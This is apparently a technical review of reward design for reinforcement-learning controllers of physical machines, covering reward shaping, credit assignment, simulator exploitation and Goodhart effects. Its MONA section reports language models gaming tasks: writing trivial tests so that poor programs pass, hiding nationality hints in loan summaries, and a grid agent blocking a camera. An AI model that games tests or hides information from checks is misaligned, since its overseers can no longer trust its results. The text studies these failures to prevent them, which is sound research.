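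Because of these difficulties, designers are tempted to reward something that happens earlier. Anzalone gives partial beam transmission as an example from accelerator tuning, where the true outcome is known only at the end of the sequence. An early substitute speeds up learning, but any flaw in it may go unnoticed for a long time. The TCV policies trained for days in simulation, so researchers would have found a flaw visible only on the tokamak after all that training.

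### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, they report in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It collected reward on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

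Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row. Each move between them gives a reward of $-1$, and stepping from the last position to the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every forward move. A step forward and a step back now earn $(3-1) - 1 = 1$ in total. Without discounting, a policy that goes back and forth for long enough will earn more than one that goes to the goal.

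The remedy is to take the bonus back when the bicycle retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general rule. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that says how promising each state is, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the term

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, these terms add

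$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr]+\bigl[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\bigr]+\dots+\bigl[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\bigr]$$

to the return. Each potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero wherever an episode can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. No action can change the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. The same argument holds from any later state $s$, so the shaped values are $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. This shift does not depend on the action, so the best action in each state does not change. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

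In the row of four positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 add 3 to the reward for each forward move and subtract 3 for each backward one. Moving forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except rescaling it by a positive factor, may make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

The ideal potential is the best return available from each state. With this potential, the shaped reward averages zero for every best action and less than zero for every other action, so comparing average immediate rewards would be enough to find a best action. These values are unknown before training, but a rough estimate can help. For a grid in which moves succeed 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8,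 and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

### What shaping leaves unchanged

Potential-based shaping preserves the flaws of the original reward. If a designer adds a potential to the drag-only reward for the cylinder, steady sideways blowing still scores best, and a good potential may help training find it sooner. Shaping is useful for speeding up learning when the reward already ranks policies correctly.

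The guarantee also depends on details that are easy to get wrong. If the designer leaves out the $\gamma$ and uses $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the policy receives an extra $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ at every step, which rewards it for lingering in promising states. The potential should also be set to zero when an episode ends. Suppose the potential is minus the distance from the target in centimeters, and an episode ends because the plasma crosses a forbidden limit 20 cm from the target. Setting the final potential to zero adds 20 to the reward at that step. This cancels earlier shaping penalties rather than rewarding the failure, and without it the ranking of policies could change. A penalty for crossing the limit belongs in the original reward.

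The theorem also does not guarantee that training will reach the optimum. A misleading potential can slow learning, and two finite training runs with the same optimum can end with different policies. Even so, shaping suits cases like the snowflake plasma on TCV, where a strict score was accurate near the target but gave almost no guidance far from it. A team could keep the strict score as the reward and use a more lenient score as the potential.

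### Setting a beam line one magnet at a time

Ibrahim, Derkach and colleagues (2025), in *Optimisation of the Accelerator Control by Reinforcement Learning*, encountered late effects in a simulated positron beam line at the Budker Institute in Novosibirsk. Their policy sets the currents of seven focusing magnets in order, one per step. Simpler rewards, such as one based only on the particle count at each step, failed. They attribute this to the "non-greedy nature of beamline effects", meaning that the setting with the fewest particle losses now may lead to losses later. Each magnet focuses the beam in one direction and spreads it in the other, so a beam can pass one magnet intact and hit the wall further on.

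The paper gives no data on the failed runs, so it is unclear whether the reward ranked policies wrongly or was only hard to learn from. Some arithmetic suggests that the ranking was at least part of the problem. Suppose one policy loses 100 of 1,000 particles at the first magnet and delivers 900. Another loses nothing until the last magnet and delivers 600. Adding up the count after each magnet, without discounting, gives

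$$7\times900 = 6{,}300 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 6\times1{,}000+600 = 6{,}600$$

so the worse policy wins. A reward for the *change* in the count would avoid this, because the changes add up to the number delivered minus the number at the start. This is the same telescoping sum as in potential-based shaping.

Ibrahim and colleagues chose a different repair. Their reward at magnet $i$ is

$$R_i = (N_i - N_0) + (N_f - N_0) - \sqrt{f^2 - j^2}$$

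where $N_0$, $N_i$ and $N_f$ are the particle counts at the start, at the magnet and at the target, $f$ is the target's position, and $j$ is the point at which the beam has lost its last particle (equal to $f$ if some arrive). With this reward, the policy delivered every particle of a normal beam. It delivered 67.6% of one whose emittance was sixteen times as large. There is no comparison with an operator or another method, so the second figure is hard to judge.

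The formula can penalize losing the whole beam less than losing half of it, because no term is ever positive and the episode ends when no particles are left. Losing the whole beam at the first magnet incurs a single penalty of $2N_0$ plus the distance term. If half the beam is lost there and the other half reaches the target, the penalty is $N_0$ at each of seven magnets, which adds up to more unless the distance term is very large or discounting is heavy. The trained policies did not exploit this, perhaps because no single magnet could stop the whole beam.

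### Moving the reward to its cause

Even a reward for the change in particle count can penalise the wrong magnet, since it registers a loss where the particles hit the wall. RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, tries to move the reward back to the action responsible. They train a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of the episode so far, to predict the final return at every step. The new reward is the change in this prediction:

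$$\tilde r_t = \hat G_t - \hat G_{t-1}, \qquad \hat G_{-1} = 0$$

If the predicted number of delivered particles falls from 900 to 700 when the policy sets the third magnet, that step receives a reward of −200, even if the particles aren't lost until the sixth. These changes in the prediction add up to the final prediction, and a correction at the end makes up any difference from the actual return. Every episode therefore keeps its total reward, and without discounting the best policies stay the same. The flaws of the original reward also remain, as they do with shaping.

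Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared RUDDER with potential-based shaping in a small grid where each episode lasted 20 moves and only the first two mattered. The right pair of moves gave a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gave 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the right pair much faster than shaping did, and its advantage grew exponentially with the delay, even though the shaping potentials came from the same kind of prediction that RUDDER used. Shaping left the 150 at the end of the episode, so the learning algorithm still had to propagate it back to the first two moves.

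The advantage was smaller on 52 Atari games, most of which do not have such long delays. RUDDER learned faster than the standard algorithm PPO on 32 games and slower on 20, and ended with the higher score on 29. Its network also has trouble with very long sequences. For Atari, the team cut episodes into pieces of 500 frames. One second of plasma on TCV has 20 times as many steps.

Newer methods try to identify causes directly. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, tests statistically which parts of the state change more often after one action than after another, and gives credit only to the decisions that control them. On a task with a 50-step delay, this method needed an average of 1,532 episodes over 20 runs, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. One run took 7,757 episodes, while the other nineteen averaged about 1,205. The task was also easy for this method because it had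 two actions, a fully visible state and only one decision that mattered. Language-model researchers also redistribute reward, across segments of a model's written reasoning in *RREDCoT* (2026) and across turns in a conversation in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026).

Discounting complicates the guarantee. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) describes a redistribution that keeps the total reward but allows the learning algorithm to discount afterwards, so moving a penalty changes its weight. In the 10 kHz example, correctly moving the penalty for the damage back to the command that caused it raises the weight from $2\times10^{-44}$ to 1. This changes the objective, usually for the better. But if the predictor wrongly credits an action, it removes the credit only when its prediction is corrected later, and discounting may make that correction too small to affect a policy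 with a short horizon.

### Late readings

Late sensor readings need a different remedy, because the policy lacks information about the current state. Suppose a beam is 1 mm off target, each command shifts it by the requested distance, and the position reading is two steps old. A policy that corrects the full error in each reading will command −1 mm three times before the readings reflect the first correction, and by then the beam will be 2 mm off target on the other side.

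Adding the last two commands to the observation solves this. After the first correction, the policy still receives a reading of 1 mm, but the observation also includes the −1 mm command, so the policy can infer that the beam is on target. In general, a reading that is $d$ steps old and the $d$ commands since then contain everything the policy needs to predict the machine's current state, if the old reading described the machine completely. If it did not, the observation should also include earlier readings. Anzalone mentions this practice for accelerators, where a single beam-position reading is not enough to predict what happens next.

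The drawback is a larger input. With 19 coils and a delay of one millisecond at 10 kHz, the policy needs 190 extra numbers. If the delay varies, the input must also include the age of each reading. During training on a real machine, the reward computed from a late reading should be assigned to the step at which the sensor took the reading, which requires accurate time stamps. A simulator avoids this assignment problem because it can compute the reward from the present state while giving the policy only the delayed readings.

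### Surrogate outcomes

Some outcomes arrive too late for any of these methods. A coil may crack after ten thousand discharges, long after training has finished. Designers then need a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that predicts the late one. For the coil's lifetime, the surrogate could be temperature or mechanical vibration.

Good prediction in old data is not enough. If $S$ is the surrogate and $Y$ the late outcome, the surrogate is safe to optimise when

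$$E[Y \mid S, \pi] = E[Y \mid S]$$

for every policy $\pi$ that training might produce. In words, once the surrogate is known, it must not matter which policy produced it. This fails if a policy can affect the late outcome by some route that the surrogate misses. Temperature may predict coil damage well under a conventional controller that changes currents slowly. A learned policy that reverses the currents rapidly could keep the coils cool and still wear out their supports.

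The COSY reward was a surrogate that left out the beam's angle. Two policies can produce the same spot on the screen at different angles, and the ring may accept one beam better than the other.

A team can test a surrogate by following a few runs of each new policy until the late outcome arrives, then comparing that outcome with the prediction. The old data should also include varied behaviour, because the team cannot tell from one controller's logs whether the relation between surrogate and outcome holds for another. Each test takes as long as the outcome takes to arrive, but training can continue on the surrogate while the team waits if the machine can tolerate a mistake.

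### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Most of these remedies help a policy take account of the distant future. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue for the opposite when nobody fully trusts the reward. They are concerned with multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy needs at least two steps to earn an undeserved return. Only a policy that looks far enough ahead will take the first step for the sake of the second.

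Klassen's row of positions, with its faulty bonus for moving forward, shows how a longer horizon can create a reward hack. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the goal is worth about 103 and going back and forth forever about 51. Above roughly 0.995, going back and forth is worth more. A team that raised the discount factor that far to give more weight to later rewards would get a policy that goes back and forth forever, like the circling bicycle.

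MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The policy maximises only the reward for its next action:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\,\bigl[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here $r^I$ is the ordinary immediate reward. The approval $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what follows. The overseer can be a person, another model or a hand-written function. Foresight then comes from the overseer, and the policy gains nothing from a clever plan unless each step looks good to the overseer.

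The experiment closest to machine control uses a small simulated grid. The policy is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole, for a reward of 1. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The policy can instead block the camera with one box and then get both into the hole, for a reward of 2, minus a small penalty for each step. Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the values of a policy that did the task properly, and varied how many steps ahead the training optimised. With accurate approval, a one-step horizon produced the intended behaviour and long horizons led to blocking the camera. When they added noise to the approval, very short horizons failed at the task, but a range of intermediate horizons still solved it without hacking.

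This approval resembles the potential in potential-based shaping, but it changes which policy is best. In shaping, the later terms of the sum cancel the earlier ones. A one-step policy does not count the later terms, so nothing cancels and the approval determines what is worth doing in the long run. MONA can therefore remove a flaw that shaping would preserve, but it takes on any flaws in the overseer's judgement.

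Farquhar and colleagues also trained language models on two-step tasks, using the same feedback for MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then a program to pass them. Under ordinary training, it wrote correct but trivial tests, so poor programs earned high rewards. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. In the other task, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary. The team built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without that information.

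MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on real outcomes. In the loan task, the team tried basing approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made from it. The trained model learned to hint at nationality again, because the hints improved those decisions. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that stores the expected test answers, and it loses good strategies that the overseer does not recognise. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems, because the harm they can do is still limited.

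None of these experiments involved a physical machine. For slow tuning, such as the PSI cyclotron with its ten-second steps, a physicist could plausibly judge each adjustment. For plasma control at 10 kHz, the approval would have to come from a formula or a trained model. With a one-step horizon, that formula or model would have to account for almost everything a voltage does to the plasma. If its designers did not know about coil strain, the policy could still strain the coils as before.

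The right horizon therefore depends partly on which signals the team trusts. A long horizon is safe in the simulated qubit problem, where the policy cannot alter how the computer calculates the final fidelity. If later rewards come from a sensor that the controller can heat, shield or saturate, a long horizon makes it worthwhile to spend early steps manipulating the sensor.

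## Training in an imperfect simulator

During training in a simulator, the reward formula scores states that the simulator computes, and some of those states are wrong. If the errors make a behaviour look better than it is, training favours that behaviour. This is called model exploitation, and it can happen even when the reward formula expresses the true objective perfectly.

Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, describe an example with simple physics. They trained a policy to swim a soft robotic fish to a target. Their simulator is fast because the force on the tail depends only on its speed at that instant, so the simulated fish leaves no wake. If the tail swings with amplitude $A$ at frequency $f$, then

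$$v = 2\pi f A, \qquad F_{\text{thrust}} \propto v^2$$

In the simulator, a wide stroke once a second produces the same thrust as a flutter a tenth as wide, ten times a second. A real fish gets its thrust from vortices, which it creates with large strokes. When the policy could command the motor directly, it settled on the flutter. The reward was mainly the distance to the target, which is what the team cared about, so the flaw was in the simulated water. The reward also lightly penalised large actions, which may have led the policy to choose small strokes. Maloney and colleagues expect, with some qualification, that the flutter would fail in real water.

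### Telling a bad simulator from a bad formula

Model exploitation and reward misspecification look the same during training, because the return rises in both. They differ in what happens when a team runs the policy on the machine and applies the training formula to the recorded data:

| Case | Return in the simulator | Return on the machine, same formula | Scientists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
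| Sound reward and simulator | High | High | Good |
| Misspecified formula | High | High | Bad |
| Model exploitation | High | Low | Bad |

The policy kept the real plasma at TCV stable, so the coil strain came from a fault in the reward formula, not in the simulator. If a policy is too risky to run on the machine, researchers can test it in a second simulator that does not share the first simulator's simplifications.

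A low return on the machine can have other causes. Anzalone separates errors in the simulator from drift in the machine, which may come from temperature, radiation damage or mechanical settling. A policy can also do worse on hardware because the simulator is slightly wrong everywhere, even if the policy has not learned to exploit the errors. This may have happened in *HandelBot* (2026), where a policy for a piano-playing robot hand did well in simulation but worse on the real hand because the simulated motor control and key presses did not match the real ones. In *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing*, Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues (2023) report that their early policies for steering and focusing the ARES beam performed well in simulation and failed completely on the accelerator, but they do not diagnose the failures. To look for exploitation, a team could test saved policies from several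 stages of training on the real machine. If the simulated return keeps rising while the real one falls, the policy is probably learning to use the simulator's errors.

Sometimes either the reward or the simulator could explain a problem. *Batch Spacing Optimization via Reinforcement Learning* describes a policy, trained only in simulation, that times the magnets injecting beam into CERN's Super Proton Synchrotron. The policy led to slightly higher losses than the existing method. *Poster Batch Spacing via RL* describes tests in which the circulating beam still oscillated more than the injected beam after the policy had settled, until somebody shifted all the magnet timings together by hand. The reward may have given too little weight to balancing the two oscillations, or the simulator may have had a timing offset.

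### A theorem about model exploitation

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise definition. A transition model specifies how likely each next state is after a given state and action. Let $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under transition model $\mathcal T$, with the reward formula fixed. Two models $\mathcal T$ and $\mathcal T'$, such as a machine and its simulator, are exploitable if the available policies include a pair with

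$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi)$$

In other words, $\pi$ is better on the machine and $\pi'$ is better in the simulator.

The main theorem applies when the set of policies contains an open set, roughly a policy together with every small change to its action probabilities. Any two models are then exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. At each policy, the proof compares the small changes that raise the return fastest under the two models. If these changes point in different directions, some other change raises one return and lowers the other, which makes the pair exploitable. If they point the same way throughout a small region, the models must rank all the policies identically. This follows because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action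 probabilities, so its values in a small region determine its values everywhere.

The theorem holds even for the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance is. But it proves only that a misranked pair exists. Training may never find these two policies, and the difference in their returns may be negligible. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, which a plasma or a beam does not have.

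A team choosing among five finished controllers has a finite set of policies, which contains no open set, so the theorem does not apply. The paper's statement that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets" is stronger than what it proves. For reward functions, every finite set of policies, apart from some degenerate cases, is guaranteed to allow a proxy that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair (it may, for example, score two of them equally). Transition models have no such guarantee, as a set of three policies shows. In each of two states, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. One policy always picks the rewarded action, one does so in only one of the states, and one never does. Every simulator ranks them in that order, however badly it predicts the next state, so exploitation is impossible.

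A simulator may rank a shortlist of controllers incorrectly, so the team has to test the ranking. Even a correct ranking may not help much, because the shortlist came from a search over a far larger set, and that search may have favored controllers that exploit the simulator's errors.

The definition adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, replacing the two reward functions with two transition models. Every exploitable pair of models can be recast as reward hacking, because some other reward function always reverses the order of the same two policies on the real machine. But not every case of reward hacking can be recast as an exploitable pair of models. If the reward depends only on the action, and each of two policies always repeats its own action, only a different reward, not a different simulator, can reverse their order. Although the recasting works mathematically,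 in practice one still has to fix the simulator or the policy's access to it.

The paper also derives a horizon within which large reversals cannot happen. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any one-step outcome. No pair of policies can then be reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ under both models if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

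With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is at most 10, and ruling out reversals larger than 1% of that requires $\delta$ below about 0.0011. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same 1% guarantee requires $\delta$ below about 0.0001. The bound covers the worst case, and in two worked examples it only excluded reversals above 8.8 and 8.5, while the largest real ones were 0.66 and 4.35. It is also of little use for a deterministic physics code. If the code places the beam even slightly off its true position, the predicted and true outcomes do not overlap, so $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$ steps.

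### Fitting the simulator to the machine

The obvious remedy is to improve the simulator. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a team fits the simulator to measurements (as the LIGO team did), trains a policy, runs it on the hardware and uses any discrepancies to refine the simulator.

Fitting corrects wrong parameter values, but it cannot add physics that the equations leave out. Maloney and colleagues fitted fifteen fluid coefficients to recordings of the fish swimming. The model had no wake, so fitting inflated the other coefficients to make up for it, and the angular drag of the fin came out at 18.3, compared with 0.8 for the head. Such a model can reproduce the recorded swims and still be wrong about a flutter at frequencies outside the recordings.

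The choice of data matters for the same reason. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) compares two ways of collecting data on four standard control tasks, with a physics simulator standing in for the real world. When the data came from a learner that only pursued reward, policies trained in the resulting model failed on three of the four tasks. When the data collection aimed at robustness, the policies came close to the best possible return on all four. Laboratory logs resemble the first kind of data, since they mostly record controllers in normal operation. A tokamak team can't reasonably lose plasmas on purpose to fill the gaps in its logs, but it can add small, safe variations to ordinary runs.

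Better predictions do not guarantee better policies. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined a neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and tested the resulting policies in a separate physics simulator. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the published network. All of them predicted the test physics better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed. The ten recorded episodes published with the network contain no falls, the most important kind of failure, so a simulator trained on them has no example of one.

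In the audit, training the network on its own multi-step predictions also gave lower errors after 368 steps on all ten episodes, but training it one step at a time gave lower errors after a single step. A team that checked only the next step would have picked the simulator that was worse over long runs. Even an accurate fit goes out of date as the machine drifts, so the team has to repeat the measurements.

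### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains a policy on many versions of the simulator. At the start of each episode, the software draws a set of physical parameters $\rho$ from a distribution $P$ and holds them fixed until the episode ends. Training then maximises the average

$$E_{\rho\sim P}\bigl[J_\rho(\pi)\bigr]$$

where $J_\rho(\pi)$ is the expected return with those parameters. Suppose an honest policy earns 1 with any parameters, while a trick earns 2 in a tenth of the range and nothing elsewhere. In a single simulator that happens to lie in that tenth, the trick wins. Averaged over the range it earns only 0.2. But a policy that earns 1.2 in nine tenths of the range and nothing in the rest averages 1.08, so it beats the honest one and will fail if the real machine lies in the remaining tenth.

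For the beam line at COSY, Awal and colleagues varied the incoming beam's shape, angle, offset and number of particle clusters. They also varied the strength and starting values of the magnets and added an offset to the magnet readings. The policy received the current observation and the previous seven, which let it infer how the line it was controlling behaved.

Awal and colleagues then removed one component of their method at a time and compared the resulting policies on five live tasks that used only the steering magnets. Removing domain randomisation hurt performance most. Removing simulated sensor noise did less harm, though still a noticeable amount, and removing the history of observations also clearly increased the error. They show the errors in a bar chart and discuss them without numbers, so readers can rank the effects from the text but can't work out percentages. They do not mention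 training each version more than once, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

At ARES, Kaiser and colleagues varied the incoming beam and the misalignments of the magnets and screen in simulation, over wider ranges than they expected on the real machine. The policy now worked on the accelerator without further training, but less well than in simulation. Its typical error was 4 micrometres in simulation and 24 on the accelerator, where the screen is accurate only to about 20. It beat Bayesian optimisation, a search method that learns during tuning, in 96% of 300 simulated trials. On the accelerator it won 13 of 22 trials, although the search method was allowed more steps. They suspect that the policy had slightly overfitted to the simulator despite the randomisation.

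Randomising a simulator's parameters does not add physics missing from its equations. Maloney and colleagues varied the fish's fluid coefficients by 20% in each direction. If the thrust is $c\,v^2$, changing $c$ scales the thrust of the wide stroke and the flutter equally, so the flutter remains just as attractive. To make it less attractive, the simulator would need an equation in which frequency and amplitude have separate effects. Widening the ranges does not solve this problem, and the policy may perform less well on the real machine because it must cope with more possible machines.

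### Sensor noise in training

A simulator gives exact readings unless the designer adds noise, so a policy trained in it may depend on differences too small for real instruments to detect. Awal and colleagues added fresh random noise to the observations at every step. Maloney and colleagues measured the noise, delays and dropped camera frames on their hardware and rounded the figures up.

Random noise that averages zero does not prepare a policy for a constant calibration error, which is why the separate offset in COSY's magnet readings was useful. The designer also has to simulate outright sensor failure separately. The noise leaves the simulated physics unchanged, so a strategy that exploits errors in the physics will still work in the simulator if it doesn't need precise readings.

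### Keeping the policy where the model is reliable

If a team knows where its simulator is poor, it can keep the policy away from those conditions. Maloney and colleagues found that the details of the restriction matter. When they capped the motor's speed, the policy reduced the amplitude and raised the frequency to reach the same speed. Smoothing the commands pushed the frequency higher still. They succeeded when they let the policy choose only the settings of a rhythmic signal, whose frequency could not exceed the range in which they had fitted the fluid model.

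With this restriction, the policy transferred to a real robotic fish in an outdoor pool. It came within 5 cm of the target in 11 of 22 attempts with a fixed target, and in 5 of 8 with disturbances. The policy transferred even though the simulated motor responded instantly and the real one had a delay of about 14 milliseconds, which the team measured only afterwards. A simulator error may do little harm if exploiting it doesn't increase the policy's reward. However, the restriction did not correct the motor model, and it rules out any good gait above the frequency limit.

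A penalty is a softer version of the same idea. The designer subtracts a charge from the simulated reward wherever the model is uncertain:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ measures the uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For known weaknesses, the designer can write $u$ by hand, for example as the distance from the range of the fitted data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* summarises a stricter method from 2020, MOReL. When the simulated policy enters a region of high uncertainty, MOReL sends it to a state it cannot leave. Both approaches can reject a good strategy only because it is unfamiliar.

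For a learned simulator, a common choice of $u$ is the disagreement among several models, which tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and differ where they had little. The system that Singh audited uses the standard deviation of five predictions. This estimate ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, but greatly understated their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. If the errors were normally distributed, the estimate would be about 17 times too small. A larger $\lambda$ could correct a constant factor, but Singh found that even a separate correction for each prediction length fixed only part of the problem.

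Disagreement between models cannot reveal an error they all share. The five predictors in Singh's audit shared most of their network, which tends to make their predictions too similar. Separate networks trained on the same logs can still all be wrong where those logs have gaps, and a hundred fish simulators that omit the wake would all score the flutter as highly as the wide stroke. A team can reduce this risk by including a model built on different physics, such as a slower fluid code, and running it on the behaviour the policy has learned.

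## How far a flawed reward can be optimised

A flawed reward seldom does harm at the start of training. An untrained policy wastes most of its actions, and reducing that waste raises almost any sensible reward, so the true objective at first improves along with the proxy. Later, the true objective may fall while the proxy keeps rising. The reason is largely geometric and is easiest to see by treating each policy as a point in space.

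### Policies as points

The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state and takes each action there:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

A visit at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$. If the episode never ends, the entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for TCV's discount factor of 0.99. The expected return is each entry times its reward, added up:

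$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

The proxy return and the true return are therefore both linear in the occupancy measure. Neither is linear in the action probabilities, because early actions affect which states come later.

With finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a flat-faced solid that usually has many dimensions. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. On each face, the policy never takes a particular action in a particular state. Training moves the policy's occupancy measure through this polytope. Because the return is linear in the occupancy measure, at least one corner has the highest return.

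### A proxy that helps and then harms

Suppose a controller prepares a particle beam. At each step it can wait, polish the magnet settings, or deliver the beam, which ends the episode. The physicists want the beam, so the true reward is 1 for delivering it and 0 for anything else. The proxy reward is 0.6 for delivering it and 0.8 for each step of polishing. The discount factor is 0.5.

Let $x$ be the discounted number of deliveries and $y$ the discounted number of polishing steps. A policy that delivers immediately is at (1, 0). One that polishes forever is at (0, 2), since $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$, and one that waits forever is at (0, 0). Every other policy lies in the triangle with these corners. The true return is $x$ and the proxy return is $0.6x+0.8y$.

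Starting from the policy that waits, the proxy rises fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8). That path reaches the edge of the triangle at the point (0.6, 0.8), and from there the only way to raise the proxy further is to slide along the edge to (0, 2):

| Point | Behaviour | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Always waits | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Delivers with probability 3/7 at each step, otherwise polishes | 1.0 | 0.6 |
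| (0, 2) | Always polishes | 1.6 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | Delivers at once (not on the path) | 0.6 | 1.0 |

On the first leg of the path, the policy waits less, which raises both the proxy return and the true return. At the edge, where the path turns, the policy has no waiting left to cut, so it starts replacing deliveries with polishing. This raises the proxy return by 0.6 and lowers the true return by 0.6. The best policy, which delivers at once, has a lower proxy return than the mixed policy at the turn.

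*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives this account of Goodhart's law for polytopes of any size. If the directions of the two rewards are less than 90° apart and training starts inside the polytope, the true return must rise until the path meets a face. The path then follows the direction along that face that raises the proxy fastest, and the true return may rise or fall. It can fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face. In the triangle these angles are 53° and 27°. If polishing were worth as much to the physicists as delivering, the true return would be $x+y$, only 8° from the proxy, and it would keep rising along the edge, from 1.4 to 2.

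The path in a realistic task meets many faces, and every turn brings a new risk that the true return starts to fall. Later turns are riskier. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along such a path, which means that the path runs less and less in the direction of the proxy. In the triangle the gain drops from 1 to about 0.45 at the turn. (A rule for stopping training early makes use of this drop.)

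The angle has to be measured within the flat space that contains the polytope. The directions perpendicular to that space are exactly the terms that potential-based shaping adds, so the angle between two rewards that differ only by such shaping is zero. Two rewards at an angle of zero rank all policies identically.

Real learning algorithms adjust the weights of a neural network and do not follow this path exactly. Karwowski and colleagues expect most of them to approximate it, because these algorithms also increase the reward in small steps. This is plausible for small updates, but a network that uses the same weights for different states may be unable to change its behaviour in one state without changing it in others, and the theory does not cover this.

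### How often the true return falls

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests to see how common the pattern is. They used small artificial worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, decision trees, and networks of up to 512 states with random transitions. For each world they drew two random rewards, called one the true reward, and mixed it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They then solved each problem with different degrees of forced randomness in the policy's choices, rather than varying the length of training, because a less random policy is more fully optimised.

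The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the tests, counting every drop, however small. The tests used random rewards. A reward that an engineer has written carefully will differ from the true objective in a less random way, so the 19.3% figure is little help in estimating how often a laboratory should expect the problem.

Further tests, mostly on random networks, changed one property at a time. Proxies at a larger angle from the true reward led to larger drops, with a correlation of 0.29, and the drops began at lower optimisation. A longer horizon also made the drops larger. By the fitted line, the average drop grew from about 0.3% of the possible range of returns with a discount factor near 0 to about 1% with a factor near 1. The number of states made no significant difference. Drops were slightly smaller when there were more actions. Karwowski and colleagues call this effect surprisingly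 significant, but the correlation is only −0.06. These effects are all weak, so a team cannot predict from the size of its problem or its horizon whether its own reward will fail.

Rising and then falling is only one of several possible patterns. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists three others: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for certain methods of selecting a language model's answers by their score, the true reward changes direction at most once as the selection becomes stricter. There is no such guarantee when training a controller, because in a polytope with three or more dimensions the true return can fall along one face and recover along the next. A team that plots the true return during training should therefore not assume that the first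 peak is the highest.

### Unhackable proxies

The obvious way to avoid all this would be a proxy that never misleads. Skalse and colleagues defined what that requires. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

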